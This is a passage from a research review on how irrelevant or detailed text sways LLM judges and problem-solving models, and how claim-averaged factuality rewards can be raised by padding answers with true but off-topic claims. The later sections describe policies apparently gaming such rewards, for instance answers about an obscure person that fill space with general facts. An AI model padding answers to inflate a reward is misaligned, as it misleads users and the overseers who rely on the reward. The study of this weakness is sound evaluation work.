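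The size and direction of the shift depended on the judge. When wrong answers came with plausible explanations, the rejection rate fell by about 20 points for the eight open models and 7 to 8 points for GPT-5.4, but rose for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Most of these models are recent, but Cai and colleagues ran them with as little reasoning as each provider allowed, so a judge that works through the image before answering might react differently. In a separate test where judges did reason first, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

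Explanations raised ratings more when the answer and explanation formed one continuous response, which is closer to how chat models write. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of wrong answers rose by 0.20 to 0.23, compared with about 0.14 in the main format. Ratings of right answers also rose more, so the larger increase could again be due to leniency.

### When detail makes judges stricter

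Elaborate text can move the threshold the other way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five judges check recommendations against restaurant reviews. A user might ask for a cheap French restaurant with good food and service. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the reviews always included the review that showed this.

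The judge saw the restaurant recommendation either alone or with one of three accounts of how an assistant had checked it: a short account, a detailed account, or an account that also included a claim to have verified the requirement in question. That claim was false when the recommendation was wrong. The judges still rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average in every condition, and in 98% of those cases they named the requirement that the restaurant broke.

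Adding a detailed account instead made judges reject more correct recommendations, raising the average from 39% to 60%. Their decision criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.59, meaning they became stricter, while their ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones (d') rose from 2.42 to 2.66. One judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the longest one. Two Claude models changed much less.

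The direction may differ because of how easily a judge could check what it read. The reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about, and about 60% of the wrongful rejections mentioned this problem. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with its restaurant, the share of correct recommendations that Qwen3-Next-80B rejected under the longest account fell from 96% to 65%. They also told the judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and instructed them to verify its claims, so more claims gave the judges more to doubt.

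This experiment can't show whether detail hides subtle errors, since the judges caught nearly all the errors with or without the added detail. When hit rates are this close to 100%, d' depends heavily on the statistical correction used for extreme rates, so its small rise means little. The result does show that a long account doesn't always make a judge more trusting.

### Limited attention, apparent evidence or outweighed errors?

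A judge may miss errors in a detailed answer because it has more claims to check and gives each one less attention. If so, d' should fall as the number of claims grows, even when the added claims are true and don't support the mistake.

The experiments with reasoning and explanations give this idea little support, but they don't test it well. In both, the judge had to assess a short final answer, which was separate from the rest of the text in the main tests, so the judge was unlikely to miss the error among other claims. The generic passage in Cai and colleagues' study added length without reducing d', but it contained almost nothing to check. Irrelevant facts and reasoning from another question did contain claims, and judges rejected more answers when these were added. We wouldn't expect that if the extra claims had merely used up the judges' attention, though text so clearly out of place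 might lead a judge to reject an answer before trying to check that text.

Wu and Aji's results fit the attention explanation better, because extra length raised GPT-4's accuracy ratings more for answers with one minor error than for correct ones. But GPT-4 may have detected the error and given it less weight in a longer answer.

Alternatively, the judge may take detail as a sign that the answer is correct. People do this too, often with good reason, since someone who knows the answer can usually explain it. If so, added text should raise acceptance only when it supports the answer. The results of Cai and colleagues' controls closely match this prediction. Specific support made judges more lenient, while a generic passage of similar style made them slightly stricter. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric had zero correlation with the loss of correct rejections.

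But stronger support didn't have a larger effect. Cai and colleagues used another language model to estimate how strongly each text implied the answer. Plain explanations scored 0.70 and chains of thought 0.49, yet chains of thought shifted the threshold at least as much. Any coherent support may be enough, or judges may respond to seeing the answer repeated.

If judges treat detail as evidence, that can also explain why DeepSeek's reasoning lowered d'. A judge that sees only the answer has to rely on what it already knows. If a judge that also sees the reasoning relies on that instead, and the reasoning is equally convincing for right and wrong answers, the judge will be worse at telling them apart. A lower d' therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge had too many claims to check.

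Cai and colleagues tested judges on 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time. The judges rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers shown alone and about 77% of the same answers shown with persuasive arguments. Not knowing the right answer therefore can't explain the whole effect. However, the test included no right answers, so it couldn't measure a change in leniency.

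The remaining possibility is that the judge detects the error but gives the answer credit for other merits. This happens when judges assess overall quality, as Wu and Aji saw in GPT-4's written explanations. It doesn't account well for the results of Cai and colleagues or Tu and colleagues, whose judges assessed only correctness. In the image study, judges changed their rating to "definitely correct" for 23% of the wrong answers they had first called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added. A judge that still detected the error would have no reason to choose that label, however good the explanation was in other ways.

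It is unclear whether added detail causes reward models to miss errors, because RM-Bench's overall scores don't show whether a model missed an error or gave extra credit for style. Nemotron's overlapping correctness scores suggest that it misses errors in mathematics and code, but they don't show that detail is the cause.

An experiment that separated all three explanations would plant one error in a checked answer and add two, eight or sixteen true, relevant claims that neither support nor contradict the error. It would add the same claims to the answer without the error, then ask the judge in separate runs whether each version contains an error and how good it is overall. If attention is limited, d' should fall steadily as claims are added. If the judge takes detail as evidence, it should report an error less often in both versions, especially when the added claims support the answer. If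 merit outweighs the error, the judge should still report the error but give a higher overall grade as claims are added.

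## Do the same distractions mislead models that solve problems?

Irrelevant text also misleads models that solve problems, but the best recent models resist most of it. In 2023, one irrelevant sentence lowered a leading model's accuracy on easy school maths from 95% to 72%. In a 2026 logic test, twenty distractors lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Many smaller models still lose much more accuracy, and so do some strong ones when the distractor closely resembles the question. Irrelevant text may still sway a model as a judge even if the model ignores it when solving problems, because a judge can't skip the parts of an answer that look irrelevant.

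### One extra sentence in a school maths problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a test called GSM-IC from 100 easy problems in GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. They added one sentence to each problem that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model has to work out Jessica's age now (24). The added sentence says that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. This distractor is on topic and contains a number, unlike CALM's remark about pasta, so a careless solver could try to use it.

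The researchers tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on 4,000 altered problems, about 40 versions of each original. Each prompt included one solved example, and the model then wrote out its own working.

| Added sentence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0 |
| Any | 72.4 |
| Off topic | 80.7 |
| On topic | 63.1 |
| Names unrelated people | 76.6 |
| Names a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem | 68.3 |
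| Number of a very different size | 74.6 |
| Number of a similar size | 70.2 |

The added sentence caused more errors when it resembled the rest of the problem. In one problem about how much Maria spends on soap in a year, the added sentence was about her neighbour buying shampoo every 10 months. With one prompting method, the model used the 10 months in its calculation and answered $960 instead of the correct $48.

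The model solved only 6 of the 100 problems in all 40 versions, but a low figure was almost certain. If it had failed each version independently 28% of the time, its chance of solving every version of a problem would have been about two in a million.

The fall from 95% may also overstate the effect of distraction. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, so the model may have barely solved some of them. Any change of wording might have caused some new errors.

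Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8% when the prompt told the model it could ignore irrelevant information, and to 76.8% when the solved example contained a distractor. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. Shi and colleagues concluded that a single irrelevant sentence can easily distract language models, but that models can learn to ignore such sentences to some extent.

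### The five small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) reached a harsher conclusion in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates to generate versions with different names and numbers. They also created a second set, GSM-NoOp, by adding statements that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

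| Model | Without the added statement (%) | With it (%) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of "up to 65%", is the drop in percentage points from Phi-3-mini's score on the original GSM8K to its score on GSM-NoOp.

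Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models copy patterns of reasoning from their training data instead of reasoning formally. In that data, remarks like the one about small kiwis may often have meant that something had to be subtracted. To test whether examples would help, they showed models eight solved versions of the same problem without the added statement. This made little difference for models that had done well on the ordinary problems. But some weaker models improved a lot, which is hard to explain if the flaw is as deep as they suggest.

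Some of the questions are also easy to read the "wrong" way. One is about how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, the difference in purchase price, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might reasonably do the same, because a condition in a question usually matters. o1-preview made a clearer error on another problem, which gives current prices and includes the detail that they were 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off when asked what the buyer should pay now.

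### More distractors and longer problems

GSM-IC adds only one distractor to each problem. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC to vary both the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps:

1. A program generates a network of quantities, some of which depend on others, and picks a chain of calculations that leads to the answer.
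2. It adds quantities that the chain doesn't need.
3. It turns each quantity into a sentence, such as one about the number of supermarkets on a campus, and shuffles the sentences.

The program has the correct chain, so it can check every step of a model's working. When the number of distractors in five-step problems rose from one to fifteen, the share of fully correct solutions fell from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1.

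These scores are strict because one faulty equation makes the whole solution count as wrong. The problems also use arithmetic modulo 5, in which 4 × 4 = 1, so some mistakes may have nothing to do with distraction. Final answers were correct more often than whole solutions, so GPT-4.1 solved more than 2% of the problems if only the final answer counts.

Yang and colleagues report that distractors do more harm in longer problems. They describe the error rate E with m distractors as

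E ∝ m^δ,

where δ for Grok-3-Beta is about 0.11 in two-step problems and 0.49 in five-step problems. The second value doesn't fit the scores above. Going from 1 to 15 distractors should multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8, but Grok-3-Beta's rose from 57 to 81%, a factor of 1.4. The exponent may have been calculated from a different measure, so the general trend is safer to rely on than the formula.

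### When longer reasoning makes things worse

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to dismiss a distractor but also more chances to follow it. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested this with very easy questions in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. The prompt says you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities or pieces of code, and then asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2.

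The models were almost always right when they were given the probability statements and did little or no reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, while OpenAI's o3 stayed above 95%.

The evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors is stronger for Claude than for DeepSeek. In one version of the experiment, the prompt asked for more or less reasoning, and Claude did worse when it reasoned for longer. In the other, Gema and colleagues sampled five responses to each question and sorted them by length. DeepSeek's large drop in accuracy appeared only in this second version, where confusion may have led to the long responses rather than the reverse.

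The effect also depended on the distractor. When the distractor was computer code, Claude's accuracy fell to about 80%, but o3's improved when it was asked to reason more. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most two points. On the hardest type of GSM-IC problem, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 stayed accurate however much reasoning they were asked to do. They used fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems, though, which was less than they used on the fruit questions.

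### How much of the early weakness remains?

The strongest models now lose little accuracy to distractors on clean logic problems. In *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of generated logic problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.65% without distractors and 98.78% with twenty, a difference of 5 problems out of 576. GPT-5.4 also lost little, while Qwen3-32B was the least robust model tested.

Some small open models do equally well. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) kept a four-step deduction fixed and added up to 128 irrelevant rules. Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 27B, which is not a reasoning model, made no errors even with all 128. But neither size nor reasoning training guarantees this resistance. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is a reasoning model, fell to 65% accuracy with only 64 rules.

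The weakness is easier to find with distractors written to resemble the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such distractors for eleven existing datasets, then removed any that helped with the answer. The table shows each model's score on four of the datasets, first without these distractors and then with them.

| Model | Competition maths | Graduate-level science | Mixed reasoning puzzles | Questions about several documents |
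|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 → 83.2 | 84.4 → 69.8 | 70.2 → 35.2 | 84.0 → 33.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 → 90.0 | 78.2 → 73.2 | 53.0 → 33.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 → 41.4 | 81.6 → 76.3 | 55.3 → 39.6 | 70.0 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.7 → 59.3 | 66.7 → 60.7 | 33.5 → 23.4 | 75.8 → 29.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely fell on competition maths but halved on the puzzles, so a single figure for its robustness would mean little. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

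In their summary, Lee and colleagues report a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models, but that figure comes from an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It also depends on their use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. This model's score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and its harmonic mean over all eleven datasets fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The ordinary average of the same scores fell from about 48 to 27, or 45%.

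*DAGGER* (2026) tested models on maths problems in a language with relatively little training text. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones, but distractors still lowered their scores by 14 to 20 points. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the problem's main person or thing, much as in GSM-IC.

So the original finding, that one irrelevant sentence badly hurts models' performance on easy arithmetic, no longer holds for leading models in English. It is harder to tell whether the GSM-NoOp results still hold, because they come from 2024 models. Tests that add irrelevant logical rules or GSM-IC's simple sentences don't test for the same mistake, which is turning a harmless remark into a calculation.

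### Why distractors work

One proposed mechanism is attention, the process by which a language model decides how much each earlier token contributes to its next step. In the standard design, token i gets a score s_i and the weight

w_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j).

The weights add up to 1, so every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 4 points higher than each distractor token. It gets 85% of the weight when there are 10 distractor tokens, but only 35% when there are 100. If the distractors resemble the question and score only 2 points below the relevant token, 10 of them reduce its weight to 42%.

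Lee and colleagues found that a four-billion-parameter model paid more attention to distractors when its answer was wrong. This is only a correlation, since a model may attend to distractors because it has already gone wrong. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives more direct evidence that extra text can make predictions worse. Irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score for the correct next word in all but one of the models tested. But related text sometimes helped. Llama 3.1 8B had favoured "love" and "football" to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, but it switched to words like "Spanish" after the prompt included a statement that people in Russia speak Russian.

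Several models made no errors with 128 irrelevant rules, so diluted attention can't be the whole explanation. A model can apparently learn to score distractors so low that even many of them have little effect.

Training may also teach a model to expect every stated fact to matter, as it does in most school problems. The best evidence for this comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 GSM-DC problems, either without distractors or with many, then tested it on problems of up to 15 steps. The table shows the percentage of fully correct solutions.

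| Training problems | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82.0 | 35.9 |
| Many distractors | 82.3 | 78.0 |

Both versions solved the clean problems equally well, so the version trained on clean problems failed with distractors because it had been trained without them, not because it couldn't do the arithmetic. The version trained with distractors was tested on the same kind, so it may have learned to recognise GSM-DC's distractors rather than irrelevant information in general. On problems of more than 15 steps with distractors, it scored only 18.6%, compared with 13.2% for the version trained on clean problems.

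The third proposed mechanism is that the model directs its reasoning to the distractors. Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the fruit questions and found that the models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors. The models also tended to try to use every piece of information in the prompt, which fits the learned-expectation mechanism too.

A variant of the test separates errors caused by distraction from errors caused by false recognition. It imitates the birthday paradox, a puzzle about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. Claude and DeepSeek treated the question as the familiar puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. When the prompt asked for a set amount of reasoning, adding more distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because the extra text made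 the resemblance to the puzzle harder to recognise. Diluted attention alone would not explain this improvement.

Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones in *DAGGER* while using about five times as many tokens, so longer reasoning isn't harmful in general. A model needs some reasoning to work out that a fact is irrelevant. Further reasoning seems to become harmful when the model has already found the answer and keeps trying to use the remaining facts.

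### How judging differs from solving

| | Solver | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Usual place of the distractor | The question | The answer |
| Usual source | The person asking, or a search tool | The model being graded |
| Task | Find one result | Check many claims and decide how much each counts |
| Best response to irrelevant text | Ignore it | Check it, then decide whether it should affect the grade |

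The last row is the main reason to be careful about applying one set of results to the other. A solver can ignore the five small kiwis once it has decided they don't matter, but a judge that skips a paragraph of background may miss a false statement in it. Background can also deserve credit if the person asking would find it useful, or lose marks if it gets in the way.

A distractor in the question can mislead a judge the same way it misleads a solver. Suppose a policy answers 185 to the kiwi problem and explains that it subtracted the five small kiwis. A judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem itself, and if it makes the same mistake, it will accept the answer. This could happen often, because both models may have learned the mistake from similar training data. Giving the judge the reference answer, 190, would prevent this error.

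The finding that distractors do more harm when they resemble the question probably applies to judges too. In Cai and colleagues' study, judges became more lenient when an explanation specifically supported the answer, but not when the added passage was generic. Resemblance may work differently in the two tasks, though, because a solver mistakes the distractor for something it needs, while a judge may treat it as evidence that the answer is right.

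Another experiment by Gema and colleagues is closer to judging, because the model had to weigh several habits to predict a student's grades. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it 8 or 16 students with their real grades largely fixed this. A judge could similarly give less weight to correctness and more to qualities that only sound important, but this still needs testing, because predicting grades from habits doesn't involve checking claims.

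The effect may differ in both size and direction for judges. In these experiments, a distractor can only make a good solver worse. But a judge can also penalize an answer for the distractor, as most of Tu and colleagues' judges did, and so reject a wrong answer it would otherwise have accepted.

Repeated attempts may help a judge less than they help a solver. In GSM-IC, at least one of 20 attempts was right for 99.7% of problems. Distracted solvers can go wrong in many ways, so the right answer can be the most common one even if most attempts fail. A judge that only accepts or rejects has one way to be wrong, so the majority verdict is wrong whenever most of its verdicts are. If extra detail makes it accept a wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of 21 independent verdicts will accept that answer about 83% of the time.

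None of these problem-solving studies reports how well the same models judge answers that contain the same distractors. Wang and colleagues' experiment with the hiking sentence comes closest. The sentence swayed the same five models more when they compared answers than when they answered exam questions. A model that resists a distractor in one task may therefore not resist it in the other, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

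Cai and colleagues' test on easy questions also measured both solving and judging, but added persuasive text only when the models were judging. It still shows that a model that can solve a problem may accept a wrong solution to it.

GSM-DC includes a process reward model, a judge that scores each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. Yang and colleagues trained it on solutions with inserted irrelevant steps and arithmetic errors. They then used its scores to choose between possible next steps while their best small model was solving problems. On problems longer than those the small model was trained on, its share of fully correct solutions rose from 18.6% to 24.2%. So a judge trained on distractors can help a model solve problems that contain them, but the gain doesn't show how often the judge approved an irrelevant or faulty step.

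## Can true but irrelevant claims raise a factuality reward?

True but irrelevant claims can raise a factuality reward that scores an answer by the share of its claims that evidence supports. Under one published reward of this kind, adding five easy off-topic truths to a short answer with one error raises the score almost as much as correcting the error. Whether policies learn to exploit this is less certain. The reward's developers saw signs of it when they left out a relevance term, but the training run in an independent reproduction was too short to settle the question.

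### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Long answers often mix true and false statements, so a single verdict of right or wrong says little about them. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out a method that later metrics adapted:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, each with one piece of information.
2. A search finds evidence for each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
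4. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, known as factual precision.

The scorer gives every claim the same weight. An answer that says only that sunlight takes eight seconds to reach the Earth scores 0%. Adding three true facts about the Sun's surface raises its score to 75%. Unlike a judge that overlooks an error, the scorer detects this one and gives it no credit, but the irrelevant facts outweigh it.

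FActScore's human graders marked as irrelevant 8 to 15% of the facts in biographies written by three AI systems. The published score is the share of all facts that were marked as supported, so an irrelevant fact lowers it as much as a false one. The automatic version only checks whether the source supports each fact, so an irrelevant fact can still count as supported.

SAFE, a later metric that looks for evidence with Google Search, has a step that removes irrelevant claims. But Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that this step also removed claims worth checking and added time and cost. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also calls the step unnecessary. VeriScore omits it and extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, leaving out opinions, advice and fiction. Irrelevant facts still get through because, in an answer about a gardener,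 general facts about gardening are as easy to verify as facts about that person.

VeriScore combines precision with a measure of recall, min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the median number of claims for that type of question. This measure counts an answer's supported claims, not how many of the needed facts it includes, so supported filler raises recall as well until S reaches K.

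### Trivial claims inflate the score

To show how easily these scores can rise, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, fine-tuned a small Mistral model to write biographies full of obvious statements, such as that a footballer "is part of a football squad". This raised its FActScore from 54.0% to 83.0%. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after similar training.

SAFE's relevance step didn't prevent this. Mistral's SAFE score still rose from 61.7% to 84.8%. The obvious statements were uninformative but about the right person, so a relevance check was unlikely to remove them.

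In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested whether such statements could compensate for errors. They extracted the supported claims from ordinary biographies, had GPT-3.5 falsify about half of them, and merged the claims into new biographies. They then appended sentences from the fine-tuned models. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals.

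The corrupted versions may not have been much less accurate than ordinary biographies to begin with, since about half of their claims were still true and Mistral's ordinary biographies scored only 54%. The experiment also produced the bad text deliberately, so it shows a weakness in the metric but not what a policy trained on that metric would learn.

### When does one more claim pay?

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore's method in a reward for reinforcement learning. If an answer has T claims and evidence supports S of them, the reward is

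S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ.

The first term is close to factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, J is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

Suppose the policy adds one claim, and the probability that the evidence supports it is p. The expected first term becomes (S + p)/(T + 2), which is higher than before when

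(S + p)(T + 1) > S(T + 2), or p > S/(T + 1).

So an extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current score on this term. Under plain precision the rule is nearly the same, p > S/T, but more claims can't raise the score of a fully correct answer, which is already 1. With 1 added to the denominator, S/(T + 1) is always below 1, so a claim that is certain to be supported always raises the score.

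The table shows what happens to an answer with five claims, one of them false.

| Change to the answer | Supported claims | All claims | S/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 0.667 |
| Remove the false claim | 4 | 4 | 0.800 |
| Add five off-topic truths | 9 | 10 | 0.818 |
| Correct the false claim | 5 | 5 | 0.833 |
| Correct it and add five truths | 10 | 10 | 0.909 |

With a sixth off-topic true claim, the uncorrected answer would score as high as the corrected one. The policy has to identify the false claim to correct or remove it, but it can add easy true claims without doing so.

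Adding filler is even more effective at raising the score when most of an answer is wrong. A biography with 29 claims, 12 of them supported, scores 0.414. Removing one false claim raises the score to 0.429, but adding one statement that is certain to be true raises it to 0.433. Adding a truth helps more than removing an error in any answer where evidence supports fewer than half of the claims. Adding two truths raises the biography's score to 0.452, while correcting one error raises it to only 0.448. Jiang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Obvious statements raised Mistral's FActScore by 29 points on biographies but only 7 on geography, where its ordinary answers already scored 80%.

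The first term doesn't reward irrelevant truths more than relevant ones. The policy has an incentive to go off topic when it runs out of relevant claims that are likely to be supported. For example, if it knows little about an obscure Japanese painter, another claim about the painter's life might have a 30% chance of being supported, while a general claim about Japanese art might have a 95% chance.

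The probability p is the chance that the search finds support for a claim, which can differ from the chance that the claim is true. If the search finds no evidence for a correct but obscure detail, that detail scores the same as a false one. Well-known background facts are easier to find on the web, so the reward can favour them even when the policy could produce the obscure detail.

The incentive to add true but irrelevant claims depends on the reward averaging over claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares Chen and colleagues' reward, as a baseline, with an all-or-nothing reward that penalises any factual inconsistency, so adding true claims can't offset an error. Rubrics that give credit for each included element have a similar weakness, which *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses by also measuring the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct.

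### The terms for detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues included the other two terms because they expected the first to cause problems. A policy can get high precision by writing one safe fact instead of fifty, so the second term rewards a larger number of supported claims. But that term also rewards filler, which is one reason for the third. In their extreme case, a model recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

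A milder version had appeared in early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, that it had few details about his work, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

In the paper's main model, the relevance term has a weight of 0.1 and the detail term has a weight of zero. The relevance bonus doesn't always offset the gain from filler. In the five-claim example, the added true claims raise the first term by 0.15, so they increase the total reward even if the answer loses the bonus. In the 28-claim biography, six added true claims would be needed to make up for losing it. Filler can't lose the bonus if the judge would have preferred the original model's answer anyway.

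The bonus term can still strongly influence training. The algorithm compares four answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the answers' first terms are close, the bonus determines which answer scores highest.

Chen and colleagues tested different combinations by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with each. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column gives how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

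| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

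The second and third rows are the best evidence that policies learn to add filler. The model trained for precision and detail had the highest precision, but GPT-4o preferred its answers least. Chen and colleagues examined those answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. They don't report how many, though, and a judge can dislike an answer for other reasons.

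Adding the relevance term to the precision reward raised the preference rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than 2. Some of that rise is expected, since training rewarded answers that a judge preferred. But the training judge was the original Llama model and the final judge was GPT-4o, so the gain wasn't limited to the judge used in training.

Filler alone also can't explain the main model's results. Adding true but irrelevant claims doesn't change the number of unsupported claims, which fell by half. To reach 68% precision with the original 22 unsupported claims, the model would have needed about 47 supported ones, but it had 29. The model may have replaced some risky claims with safe but irrelevant ones, but if it had done that often, GPT-4o would probably have judged its answers worse than the original model's.

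Some of the gain may come from vaguer claims. In one example about a New York hospital, the original model invented the number of emergency visits per year. The trained model wrote only that the emergency department was one of the busiest in the city. This claim is less informative, but it is still relevant and better than a false number. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the claims, so these results depend on VeriScore and a model judge.

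### What the reproduction found

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five methods of training models to be more factual, including this one, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They applied all five to the same Llama model Chen and colleagues had used, then scored the answers with VeriScore. They also had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question, and counted a supported claim as filler if it was labelled irrelevant.

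In biographies written by the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward, the reward rose with the number of filler claims. This is partly built into the formula, because every filler claim is also a supported claim. The pattern confirms that the incentive to add filler exists in real answers, but it doesn't show that training made filler more common.

The examples resemble the one about Leon Wildes. When asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it might not have information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 on the first term, which requires at least 13 supported claims. These examples come from an initial run without the relevance term. That term can't be negative, so including it would not have lowered these scores, but a more relevant answer could have earned an extra 0.1.

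Filler was common under every method that produced long answers. It appeared in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, with Chen and colleagues' method at the low end with 178 (36%). The fifth method, FAITH, mostly gave one-word answers and had almost no filler. The next table shows precision in percent before and after removing irrelevant claims. The general questions in the table are fact-seeking requests from a public test set.

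| Model | Biographies | Fall | General questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 → 28.3 | 6.8 | 61.8 → 49.1 | 12.7 |
| FLAME | 33.8 → 29.4 | 4.4 | 62.1 → 50.0 | 12.1 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 → 28.4 | 5.9 | 59.8 → 48.4 | 11.4 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 → 23.7 | 4.4 | 58.2 → 47.1 | 11.1 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 34.2 → 30.1 | 4.1 | 62.4 → 47.1 | 15.3 |

The falls are an upper bound and probably too large, because the filter removed many relevant claims along with the filler. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels, so the filter missed very little filler, but they confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. Even 55% may be too high, because the two researchers were instructed to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. The count of biographies with filler is probably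 too high as well, because one relevant claim wrongly labelled "irrelevant" is enough to include a biography.

### Did the policy learn to add filler?

Amatya and colleagues describe filler as reward hacking, in which the reward creates an incentive to add filler and the model exploits it. Their results support the incentive much better than the exploitation. When the filter removed irrelevant claims, the untrained model lost more precision on biographies than any trained model did. Models trained with quite different rewards also produced about as much filler as the one trained with Chen and colleagues' reward. The filler most likely carries over from the original Llama model.

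The results on general questions weakly suggest the opposite. On these questions, the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward had the largest fall, and the filter removed about 25% of its supported claims, compared with 20% for the untrained model. But this is one training run, and the labels are unreliable enough that labelling errors could explain the five-point gap.

The larger problem is that the reproduction barely tested the reward. It ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning, 11% of the published training, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose by only 0.014 between the first and last 80 steps. If the policy had learned to add filler, the number of supported claims should have increased, but it fell from 12.0 to 10.1 per biography and from 19.9 to 17.6 per general answer.

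Most of that fall came before reinforcement learning. Both versions of the method start with supervised training on example answers chosen for high precision, which tends to make answers less detailed. Reinforcement learning is the stage that might teach a policy to add filler, but in the reproduction it barely changed the number of supported claims per biography, from about 10.3 to 10.1. In the original study, the number fell from 23.5 to 17.5 during supervised training, then rose to 29.0 after reinforcement learning.

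The reproduction can't show that the relevance term is useless. Adding it made no measurable difference, but 400 steps may have been too few for any term to matter. The method also showed a small gain on biographies. With irrelevant claims filtered out, its combined score for precision and recall was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. That gain was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23.

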